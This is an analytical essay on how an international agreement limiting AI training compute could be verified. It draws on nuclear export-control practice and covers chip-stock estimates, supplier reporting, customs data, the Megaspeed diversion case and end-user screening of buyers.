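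Different assumptions about arithmetic precision and time could easily make the number of chips smaller. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures H100-equivalents by speed on 8-bit numbers because major laboratories now widely use that precision for training. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so if the hidden run also used 8-bit numbers and still reached 40 per cent of peak, it would need only about 14,500 chips. If the original run were spread over a year, it would need about 7,900 chips, or about 4,000 with 8-bit arithmetic, which is 0.02 per cent of the stock.

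The third is the type of chip. Epoch AI's figures imply that one Nvidia Blackwell chip, from the generation after the H100, is worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and Google's TPUv7 is worth about 2.3. The 100-day run would take about 11,600 Blackwells. Nvidia's customers mostly buy them in racks of 72, so the cluster would fit into about 160 racks. Using newer chips doesn't change the share of computing power, but it leaves fewer objects to trace.

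However, 29,000 chips are enough for only one run, and only if it works the first time. Developers do many experiments before a large run and need more chips to put the finished model to use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 for research, training and running its models, which was nearly sixty times as many and 10 to 15 per cent of all the AI computing power then in operation. A government that tried to match OpenAI in secret would need a share of the world's chips that would be very hard to hide, but one that only wanted to repeat a known method once would be much harder to catch. The nuclear equivalent is the difference between building an arsenal and building a single bomb, although the minimum needed for a bomb is well defined and the minimum for an AI model is not.

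### A stock that more than doubles every year

The world stock of AI chips has grown so fast that any signal share needs a date. According to Epoch AI, chip companies had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025 and about 20 million by the end of that year, close to the 22 million above. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Multiplying the mid-2025 figure by 2.6 gives about 31 million.

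A different calculation gives a higher world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large data centres account for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed total. But the 12 million includes sites still under construction, so the calculation probably mixes future chips with present ones, and 31 million seems the safer estimate for mid-2026.

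The stock of AI chips will probably be about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales would rise from about 8 million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2025 to about 20 million in the second half of 2026.

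| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Share of 22 million (end of 2025) | Share of 31 million (mid-2026) | Share of 50 million (end of 2026, projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 0.013% | 0.009% | 0.006% |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 0.13% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 5×10^26 | 145,000 | 0.66% | 0.47% | 0.29% |
| 10^27 | 289,000 | 1.3% | 0.93% | 0.58% |

The figure in the third row roughly matches the size of the largest training run in Epoch AI's public records, which was for xAI's Grok 4. Even a run twice that size would have needed little more than 1 per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

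With a fixed FLOP limit, the signal share falls by more than half each year without the violator doing anything. The share would not fall this way if the limit rose in step with the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is faster than the world's stock of chips has grown, so a frontier-sized run has taken up a growing share of the stock. But a rising limit would permit ever larger runs, which is presumably what the agreement was meant to prevent.

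The number of chips a hidden programme needs is also small compared with sales. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it ships the equivalent of 29,000 H100s in about 32 hours.

### Errors larger than the signal

Hidden chips can't be found by subtracting the chips in known data centres from all those the manufacturers have sold, because the totals are far too uncertain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model based on Nvidia's revenue and prices, which gave an estimate of 2.54 million. The two figures agree well by the standards of market research, but the gap of 460,000 chips is about forty times the 11,600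 Blackwells that the hidden run would need.

The delay between sale and use causes an even larger error. If chips take one quarter to go into service, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were. So 4 to 8 million were somewhere between the seller and a working data centre, and nobody outside the industry knows the number more precisely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the sales figures also leave out Nvidia's unsold inventory, and Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have worn out or been discarded.

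Better statistics would reduce these errors, but probably not to 0.1 per cent. Detecting a diversion that small requires a chip register, which would in principle let inspectors notice a single missing server, however large the world's stock is.

A hidden programme's chips would also make up a larger share of some countries' stocks than of the world's. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If China has a tenth of the 31 million, the 29,000 chips would be about 1 per cent of its stock, ten times the worldwide share. In a country with 50,000 H100-equivalents, they would increase the stock by more than half. Unusual imports should therefore be easiest to spot in countries with few data centres, which gives a violator good reason to hide the chips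 in a country with many.

A violator that already owns a large data centre may not need to buy anything, and setting aside part of the site would not show up in purchase records. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. The 10^26 FLOP run would use about 4 per cent of that capacity for 100 days.

### Better algorithms

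Baker suggests lowering an agreement's FLOP limit to keep pace with better algorithms. A hidden programme would then need fewer chips to exceed the limit, while the total stock of chips grows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computing needed for a given capability halves every year and that the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold. The signal share then falls by a factor of 5.2 a year:

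- at the end of 2025, 29,000 chips out of 22 million, or 0.13 per cent;
- a year later, 14,500 out of 57 million, or 0.025 per cent;
- a year after that, 7,200 out of about 150 million, or 0.005 per cent.

The true rate could be faster or slower. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. This range can't be used directly in the calculation, because it covers running models, not training them, and part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. But it suggests that a halving each year is not an extreme assumption.

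The 5,000 SWU needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. Better centrifuges reduce the number of machines a state needs, but raising each machine's output from 1 SWU a year to 10 takes a programme years of difficult engineering, whereas a better training method can spread as soon as someone publishes it.

### Runs split between sites

Developers can also divide a training run between several data centres that exchange their results over a network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of sites with 5,000 chips each. Six of these sites would be enough for the 10^26 FLOP run if splitting it did not reduce efficiency. It probably does, so the run would need slightly more chips in total.

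Splitting the chips among several sites hardly changes the signal share for the whole country, because the violator still has to get all 29,000, but it makes each purchase and each site smaller. A supplier would see six orders for 5,000 chips, perhaps from six companies, each equal to only 0.02 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025. The sites would also be less conspicuous. At the efficiency of the New Carlisle data centre, which uses about 1.1 gigawatts, a site with 5,000 H100-equivalents would need about 8 megawatts, compared with about 45 for all 29,000.

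Without restrictions, developers do large runs in a few big data centres because that is easiest. The report expects that, under an agreement, a government breaking the ban would have a reason to spread the work out. It concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

### A much lower limit for each cluster

An agreement could respond by setting the limit very low, for example by requiring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about two ordinary servers) to be registered and monitored. The smallest violation would then be 17 chips, less than 0.0001 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, which is too few for any analysis of trade figures to detect.

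The advantage is that a violation on this scale achieves very little. Sixteen H100s working at the rate assumed above would take about five years to complete 10^24 FLOP and about 500 years to complete 10^26. A violator would have to link about 1,800 such clusters, each just small enough to escape registration, to complete the larger run in 100 days. This would be far harder to organise and run than six sites of 5,000 chips each, though better methods of splitting training across sites could narrow the difference.

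A low limit also leaves inspectors with less to prove. If they find 200 unregistered chips in a warehouse, they don't have to show that the chips were part of a 29,000-chip project. But honest owners such as universities, hospitals and small companies with three servers would have to register them, and inspectors would have to track far more sites than the few dozen that could do a 10^26 FLOP run on their own.

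## Who makes the items, and who reports on the buyers

A seller can notice an odd purchase that is too small to show up in trade statistics, because it sees the buyer's name, the stated use and the delivery address. This helps only if the seller recognises that something is wrong and tells somebody who can act on it. Companies, governments and the IAEA have had decades to work out how to do this for centrifuge goods. The practice is new for AI chips, and many of the companies best placed to report are based in a country that an AI agreement would need to watch.

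### From an odd enquiry to an inspection

Between 14 October and 1 November 2006, a trading company and a second company sent the same enquiry for vacuum pumps and repair kits to three of a European manufacturer's sales agents. The agents passed the enquiries on to the manufacturer's central export control office, which immediately found them suspicious, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. A single enquiry would probably have passed as routine, since many factories use vacuum pumps. The office told the agents not to supply the pumps and notified the authorities. The pumps were apparently meant for Pakistan.

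Iranian buyers have had similar trouble. *Illicit Trade*, a collection of case studies from the Institute for Science and International Security, describes how a company and government authorities worked together in January 2009 to disrupt a sophisticated Iranian purchase. In another case, a company detected large Iranian valve orders because it looked at the goods and the end-users instead of only checking the control lists.

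A company can compare only the enquiries that reach it. If the two traders had written to three different manufacturers, each would have had one unremarkable request on file. Somebody has to combine the reports, normally a government. Albright and colleagues describe an exchange in which the government can warn the company, using intelligence about who may be behind a request, and the government learns from the company what a programme is short of. The authorities may then block the sale, or let the contact continue as a sting operation to learn more about the network.

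A refused order does not appear in customs records, because nothing crosses a border. Stewart (2014), in *Open Source and Trade Data for Non-proliferation*, separates the information that companies hold on their customers from the data that governments declare to international bodies or record for themselves. He also lists intelligence about particular procurement attempts and the requests for goods that a programme publishes. The pump enquiries existed only in the manufacturer's files. If the manufacturer had declined them without reporting them, the traders could have tried elsewhere and nobody would have known.

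The IAEA can compare trade information with what the buying state has told inspectors, which a national government usually can't do. Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance*, describe how the agency's analysts use trade information to judge whether a state's declarations are complete. If a state has declared no enrichment but its companies keep asking for centrifuge equipment, the analysts can ask it why. They also use the information to estimate how long the state would need to make material for a bomb, and that estimate influences the type, intensity and frequency of the agency's inspections.

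A supplier's report can therefore be useful without proving anything. A report about the vacuum pumps could not have shown that a hidden plant existed, but a few such reports might persuade the agency to look harder at a country. This seems a much more realistic use of procurement data than proving a violation.

### The IAEA's sources

The Additional Protocol, which many states have signed to give inspectors wider access, entitles the agency to some trade data. Under it, governments report their exports of trigger-list equipment every quarter, and the agency can ask the importing states to confirm them. The protocol does not require reports on refused enquiries or on dual-use goods, which are most of what a programme buys if it makes its own rotors.

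The IAEA set up a trade analysis unit after the Khan network came to light, and it has asked governments to put it in touch with manufacturers willing to share suspicious enquiries. Participation is voluntary, and the agency cannot demand a private company's sales records. It also needs the cooperation of the company's government. The programme therefore probably works best in countries where export controls already work fairly well, and worst in the countries where smugglers would prefer to buy.

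Combining the sources is difficult. Charatsis, Gastelum and colleagues (2021), in *The Nexus Between Strategic Trade Controls And Safeguards*, name two unsolved research problems: deciding whether records refer to the same company or person, and matching datasets that different bodies built for different purposes. A trading company's name might be spelled differently in a licence application, a customs record and a manufacturer's email. Safeguards specialists and export-control specialists also often work separately, although they want much of the same information.

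### Matching controlled goods to customs codes

Customs declarations are mandatory and cover far more trade than company reports do, but customs officers and export control officials classify goods differently. Customs authorities around the world use the Harmonised System, which sorts all goods into about 5,000 groups, each with a six-digit code. Its designers intended it for tariffs and trade statistics, not for identifying centrifuge parts.

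Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, in *Understanding nuclear trade*, give the example of pressure transducers, which measure the pressure of uranium hexafluoride in a centrifuge plant. Chemical works and semiconductor factories use them too. The control list defines the sensitive ones by technical performance, but an exporter would most likely declare them under code 9026.20, which covers almost every instrument for measuring the pressure of a liquid or gas. Conversely, some other controlled goods may each fit several codes.

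The three researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which has helped the IAEA with trade data since 2007. Their software, The Big Table, links the control lists to each other and to customs codes. An analyst can start from an entry on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, find the equivalent entry on the European Union's list, and then look up the customs codes that European experts have assigned to it.

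Price then helps narrow the results. Controlled transducers cost around $1,000 when the study appeared, more than ordinary pressure gauges but less than the most sophisticated instruments. The researchers took two years of exports to one unnamed country under code 9026.20, divided the value of each month's trade by the number of items, and kept the months when the average was between $800 and $1,200, which left a short list of shipments to ask about.

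This works well only when the trade is small or the data show individual shipments. If a country imports 20 controlled transducers at $1,000 each and 2,000 ordinary gauges at $50 each in the same month, the total is $120,000 for 2,020 instruments. The average is about $59, too close to the price of an ordinary gauge to reveal the transducers. Records of single shipments would show them, but only some countries release these. The European Union and several other countries treat a figure as confidential if it would identify a single shipment. This reasonably protects honest traders, but it can also hide rare controlled goods, because one shipment may make up the whole figure.

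The method also assumes that exporters describe their goods truthfully. It can find a buyer who relied on the vagueness of the codes, but not one who declared the transducers as something else.

A price filter should work better for AI servers than for transducers. AI servers share a customs heading with ordinary computers, so the code alone does little to distinguish them, but they cost far more. Figures in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) imply that one large Asian buyer paid about $34,000 per Nvidia chip, or some $270,000 for a server with eight of them. Few ordinary servers cost nearly that much. An analyst with shipment records could probably pick out most honestly declared AI servers by price, without a technical description.

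### How the supply of centrifuge goods spread

According to Albright and colleagues, almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that have pursued nuclear weapons in the past fifty years depended on foreign suppliers in important ways. In the 1970s and 1980s, those suppliers were mostly in Western Europe and North America, so a handful of governments could learn a good deal by talking to their own manufacturers.

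By 2013 the same researchers expected the most troublesome future suppliers to emerge in developing countries that had learned to make precise equipment but had few export controls. Their list included China, India, Turkey, Brazil and parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe. Smugglers could also get goods from the more careful industrial countries, because they had learned to deceive suppliers anywhere and to ship through countries with weak controls.

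Having more manufacturers can make a suspicious buyer either more or less likely to be reported. If each manufacturer has a 50 per cent chance of reporting a suspicious enquiry, a buyer who has to approach three of them has only a one in eight chance of avoiding a report, so searching for a willing seller is risky. But if a fourth manufacturer makes an equally good product in a country where nobody reports, the buyer can go there first.

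Reporting on buyers changes when the seller is foreign. In 2009 the US State Department learned of a planned sale from China to Iran of 25 tons of specialty steel for use in centrifuges. It told its diplomats to ask Beijing to investigate the people involved and stop the transfer, The Washington Times (2011) reported from a classified cable. The department could have acted under US law if the seller had been American, but here it had to rely on another government. The cable also threatened sanctions against the company, which suggests that the department was not counting on the seller's help.

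Staff at a manufacturer's foreign branch can also weaken detection by helping a buyer hide the real order from the head office. *Chinese citizen's involvement in the supply of MKS pressure transducers to Iran* (Stewart, Stricker and Albright, 2014) examines a scheme to supply Iran with transducers through the Chinese subsidiary of an American company. In the pump case, by contrast, the manufacturer's agents passed everything to one office whose staff knew what to look for.

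Eventually the American company may not be involved in the sale at all. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2020), a Washington research institute, noted reports that China had learned to make pressure transducers itself. It also cites United Nations experts who said North Korea bought Chinese-made transducers between 2013 and 2016. American manufacturers will not hear about such a sale, however vigilant they are.

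### Few chipmakers, many sellers

The AI chip industry is much more concentrated than the industries that make nuclear dual-use goods. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. For example, ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme-ultraviolet scanners.

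The situation is different once the chips are finished. The table lists the main suppliers at each stage and what they would normally know about the buyer.

| Stage | Suppliers | What they normally know |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet scanners | ASML only | Which factory has each scanner |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, about 90 per cent | Which company ordered the chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Which chip company or packager takes the memory |
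| AI chip design | Nvidia, with well over half of AI computing power; Google, Amazon and AMD have much of the rest | Which server maker or large cloud company buys the chips |
| Servers | Many computer makers | Which distributor or data-centre company buys the servers |
| Resale and cloud rental | Many distributors and clouds, large and small | Who takes the hardware or rents it, if they check |

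The companies easiest to supervise are the furthest from the final user. ASML could give inspectors an almost complete list of the factories with its most advanced scanners, but it couldn't tell them who will train a model on the chips those factories make. A small cloud company in Malaysia might know exactly who is renting its servers, but inspectors would first have to know that the company exists.

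The difficulty remains despite TSMC's position in the middle, since silicon it made has turned up in chips from Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions. Server makers are closer to the final buyer, but their reports on buyers are not necessarily more reliable. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people tied to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

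Some chips have no outside buyer. Google designs its own TPUs and uses many of them in its own data centres. For these there is no customer to screen and no salesperson who might become suspicious, so any independent report would have to come from Broadcom, TSMC or another company that helped make them. Google's chips are important because Broadcom's shipments of them in the third quarter of 2026 were probably about a fifth of the AI computing power that all companies sold that quarter.

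### What Nvidia knows about its buyers

Billing addresses are an unreliable guide to where AI chips go. In its annual filing for fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, Nvidia reported that customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of its revenue, but that shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2 per cent. Total revenue was about $130 billion, so more than $20 billion worth of goods billed to Singapore was shipped elsewhere. Nvidia says that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing. This practice is common among multinational companies and is not evidence of smuggling.

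Nvidia sells chips to computer companies, which build them into machines and sell these to data centres and cloud providers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "along the path, there are sources of leakages", according to The News International's *Nvidia chips may be smuggled, says Jensen Huang* (2026). He conceded for the first time in public that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Yet he also expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send them there, as CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reported. Both statements could be true if the diversion happens further along the chain, but in that case Nvidia's confidence in its direct customers would not help an inspector much.

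Senators asked most about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald notes that such rentals are generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. American officials suspect that some of the chips themselves went to China, which would be illegal. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

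When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000 or so. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. That may well be right, though Nvidia has not said how many it found in those warehouses. If the missing chips had been as fast as H100s, they would have been more than enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

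In the pump case, the manufacturer noticed a problem within weeks and told the authorities. With Megaspeed, it was mostly the government that alerted the manufacturer. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and Huang told the committee that inspections of the data centres had raised concerns. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports him saying that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment. The government requested the later audit. Huang added that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the media, like everyone else.

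It is still unclear how much warning Nvidia had. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company because they would show what officials told Nvidia about this customer. Huang has said he believes that Megaspeed did not divert chips and that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to anyone it thought would divert them.

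Nvidia's incentives also differed from the pump maker's. Refusing an order for some pumps and repair kits costs a manufacturer little, while a mistake could lead to prosecution. Refusing Megaspeed meant giving up billions of dollars. Nvidia was also lobbying for permission to sell more chips to China, and evidence of smuggling would not have helped its case. Few companies will face this situation, but no seller can be fully relied on to judge a customer it profits from.

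Supplier reports can still be useful for chips. Nvidia eventually stopped the sales, and has since created new compliance positions and a system called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. But a regulator would probably learn more by requiring reports on every large sale than by asking companies to decide which sales look suspicious. The regulator could then compare the reports itself, much as the pump maker's central office did for its agents.

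### A coalition of suppliers

Belfield proposes a similar arrangement on an international scale, called a Secure Chips Agreement. It is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ties nuclear exports to IAEA safeguards. Participating countries would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that does not comply with safeguards set by a new International AI Agency.

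The proposal has four stages. First, each advanced chip would get a unique identity, and companies would report its transfers to a registry that tracks it from the factory to its destruction. The second stage would add chain-of-custody rules, with random audits of suppliers. The third would require chips to have built-in security features, possibly including location verification. In the fourth, participating states would use access to chips to enforce the agency's safeguards.

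The registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This is an advantage of the proposal, since centrifuge goods have too many suppliers for the IAEA to cover by contacting so few. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so nearly all chip sales could go on as before.

Reports from six companies would cover most AI chip production and the purchases of several of the largest owners, but not Megaspeed or the computer makers and distributors that supply companies like it. Belfield treats these six as a minimum and expects other sellers and resellers to report too. Later experience suggests that their reports would be essential. In 2024, Belfield wrote that most assessments found diversion to be relatively small, but Grunewald now estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed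 chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

The agreement's central offer is most persuasive to countries that need to import chips. Belfield argues that these countries cannot rely on stockpiles, because each generation of chips soon falls behind the next. A country would have to stay in good standing to keep up. The offer is weaker for a state that can make adequate chips at home, as China increasingly does. It would be weaker still for the United States, because Nvidia is an American company and nobody can credibly threaten to withhold its chips from the US government. Taiwan could in theory refuse to manufacture the chips, and the Netherlands could refuse to supply the chipmaking machines, but it is hard to imagine either doing so to its most important protector.

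Belfield acknowledges that the agreement, like the nuclear treaty, would divide states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it, and China might see it as hostile. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely at first than one that also includes China.

### An agreement among the producers

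A coalition of allies could work rather like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which mainly watches buyers outside its membership. A German company that reports an Iranian enquiry exposes Iran's secret and perhaps loses a sale, but it reveals nothing about Germany's own military plans. Member governments have disagreed about particular customers, and some of their companies have made improper sales, but reporting on Iraq or Libya seldom meant reporting on themselves.

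An agreement between the United States and China to limit training would be different, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and American buyers take most of the computing power. If any country has enough chips to break the agreement in secret, it is probably the United States, whose companies would also supply the reports. China would have little reason to trust an American company's account of its sales to American laboratories, and even less to trust its account of sales to American intelligence agencies, which might forbid the company to disclose those sales. The United States would have the same problem with reports from Huawei.

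The reports would also have to reveal much more. Daley draws here on Vaynman's work with Andrew Coe on why arms control is so rare. They argue that a state needs to see enough to be confident that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection satisfies the inspecting state and is tolerable to the inspected one. The problem is worst when states can't check compliance from outside and inspectors have to enter facilities that do both permitted and forbidden work.

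The 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban were partly about on-site inspections. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two governments had other disagreements too, and the treaty they agreed on left out underground tests, the only ones that needed such visits.

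Under a centrifuge agreement, a list of rotor sales would reveal few legitimate secrets, but a complete list of AI chip sales would show how much computing power every company and government agency has, where it is, and how fast it is growing. Daley adds that records of chips in use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these records with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. Stored data might reveal more as the AI systems that analyse it improve.

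A government worried about spying may restrict what it hands over, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival, or domestic opponents of the agreement, then demand more access, and the first government becomes more worried still. Daley concludes that better monitoring technology could make agreement harder to reach, because both sides know that it would also be better for spying. This may be too pessimistic about simple supplier reports, which need not cover what a chip is computing. But even a count of chips by owner and site is sensitive if some owners are armies.

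China has already objected to American checks inside chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. It cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and claims by American experts that the technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. The regulator may have had other motives, such as encouraging Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Still, the basic objection is fair. A system that lets an American company or agency find a chip in a Chinese data centre also gives them information about the data centre, and China can't easily verify that the system does nothing else. The American government would presumably object as strongly to a Chinese-run check on its own sites.

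Daley instead proposes a technical secretariat that the two governments would run jointly. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, and the secretariat would compare narrowly specified reports with chip inventories. If something did not match, it could ask for access to a site. Daley also wants the information channels to be "filterable", so that they separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what has left its territory. For instance, the secretariat might learn that a company's purchases matched its declared stock without receiving the full list of sites. Researchers have tested ways of limiting disclosure on six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that such a system would work against a determined state.

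Reports from companies outside the United States and China might also help. ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung see a large part of the supply chain, and Beijing might find their figures easier to accept than Nvidia's. However, their home governments depend on the United States for security, and China does not recognise Taiwan's government.

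## Telling a civil buyer from a front company

A supplier's report normally names the buyer on the order form, who may not be the real user. End-user screening means finding out who will use a good and for what, ideally before it ships.

Officials and companies mostly rely on a few checks. They ask what the goods are for and whether the goods suit that purpose. They look into the buyer's history, including who owns the firm and whether any government has sanctioned its directors or refused them a licence. They compare the order with the buyer's ordinary business and sometimes visit the site. An export licence can also carry conditions, such as a ban on resale or a duty to admit inspectors, which the exporting government can enforce later.

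A dishonest buyer can invent a stated use with almost no effort, but a plausible business is harder to invent, and some front companies barely try. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that a firm called Janford Realtor acted as the buyer of AI chips bound for China. The firm had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

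### Goods that many honest firms buy

Centrifuge rotors need little screening of this kind, because hardly any honest firm orders them. Vacuum pumps and pressure transducers are harder to screen because many factories buy them, and mass spectrometers may be harder still. A mass spectrometer sorts the particles in a sample by mass, so an enrichment plant can use one to measure how enriched its uranium is. Eineman (2021) explains in *Mass Spectrometer Cases Illustrate Diversity of Iranian Procurement Efforts* that the instruments are also used in chemistry, geology and medicine. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls mass spectrometers that can measure ions of 230 atomic mass units or more.

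Order size doesn't reliably distinguish a civil buyer from a front company. A hidden centrifuge plant needs thousands of bearings but only a handful of spectrometers, so its spectrometer order can look just like a university's.

Iran obtained at least two spectrometers by claiming they were for civilian use. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found two undeclared ones at the Karaj Nuclear Research Centre for Medicine and Agriculture, and Iranian officials admitted using them in a secret programme to enrich uranium with lasers. The Australian officials who licensed the sale had been told that the instruments were for agriculture, which must have sounded reasonable given the centre's name.

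### The spectrometer cases opened in 2021

In 2021, German and American prosecutors each opened a case over spectrometers that had allegedly gone to Iran. The German case concerned Alexander J., a German-Iranian trader who worked from home near Hamburg. Prosecutors allege that in 2019 he ordered 23 items from German manufacturers for one Iranian customer, including two mass spectrometers worth €388,000. A second customer paid him €166,000 for two more. He never applied for an export licence, and the manufacturers apparently did not know what he was doing.

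For a manufacturer, this was a sale to another German company. The trader's firm advertised supplies for oil and gas companies, which do use such instruments, so the order was plausible. The strongest warning sign was the Iranian middleman behind the order, whose companies the European Union had already sanctioned for buying laboratory equipment for the nuclear programme. A manufacturer that checked only its direct customer would not have found him.

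In the American case, Reza Sarhangpour Kafrani and Seyed Reza Mirnezami allegedly used a Canadian company, Prolife Global, to buy laboratory equipment in the United States. Kafrani asked one manufacturer whether its spectrometers would be the same price if they went to the Middle East instead of Canada. The manufacturer's representative reminded him of the sanctions on Iran, and after November 2015 the manufacturer stopped replying. The two men then applied to the US Treasury for export licences, naming an Iranian food laboratory as the user, and the Treasury refused twice.

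One seller and one government department had recognised the problem, but the men then went to a second American manufacturer and allegedly told it that the equipment was for their Montreal company. They got at least two spectrometers, which went through the United Arab Emirates to Iran in September and October 2016. The second manufacturer apparently didn't know about the refusals. A shared list of refused buyers might have stopped the sale, though the men could then have tried another company name.

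It is not clear what happened to the instruments in Iran. Eineman thinks these two were probably opportunists looking for a profit, while the German trader may have been working with the Iranian government. A screen could therefore correctly flag a buyer for lying about the destination without having found part of a nuclear programme.

### The Iran deal's procurement channel

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers created a procurement channel to make this kind of judgment easier. The channel opened in January 2016, and United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231 made its use compulsory for most goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists. The exporter's government sent the Council a proposal that described the goods and named the end user. A working group of the deal's parties, including Iran, then reviewed it and made a recommendation, normally within six weeks.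 The IAEA could visit the places where Iran meant to use trigger-list equipment, and the exporting government could check on dual-use goods.

The procurement channel set up under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal made lawful purchases visible, which made purchases outside it more incriminating. Before the deal, an Iranian order for a controlled spectrometer could have come from a hospital, a university or an enrichment plant, and a foreign government had to work out which. Once the channel was open, a hospital could buy one lawfully through it. A purchase outside the channel was a violation whoever the user was, so an inspector did not have to prove that the instrument was for enrichment.

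Few buyers used the channel. According to reports to the Security Council, governments had submitted roughly three dozen proposals by mid-2018 and around fifty by mid-2021, and the Council approved about two thirds of them. Most of the others were rejected or withdrawn. Those are small numbers for a country of more than 80 million people with a large chemical industry. The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which led many suppliers and banks to avoid Iran altogether. The channel closed in September 2025, when the United Nations sanctions returned.

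The alleged German purchases took place in 2019, while the channel was open. Eineman suggests that Iran may have kept buying illicitly even though it had a lawful route. Low traffic could therefore mean that few Iranian firms needed controlled goods, that foreign sellers were afraid to apply, or that buyers were bypassing the channel, and the number of proposals alone isn't enough to tell which.

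Reviewing AI chip sales through a similar channel would take far more work. A few officials could read every proposal for Iran because, on average, fewer than one a month came in. The world's lawful trade in AI chips is worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a chip channel would have to cover only large orders or a few countries.

### Large orders for chips

A large chip order is weak evidence that the buyer is a front company, because nearly all the demand is lawful and many lawful buyers are enormous. Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle alone has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company whose chips Nvidia struggled to locate, accounted for nearly 2 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in one year, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Cotton (2025). It was an important customer, but its size alone was not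 unusual.

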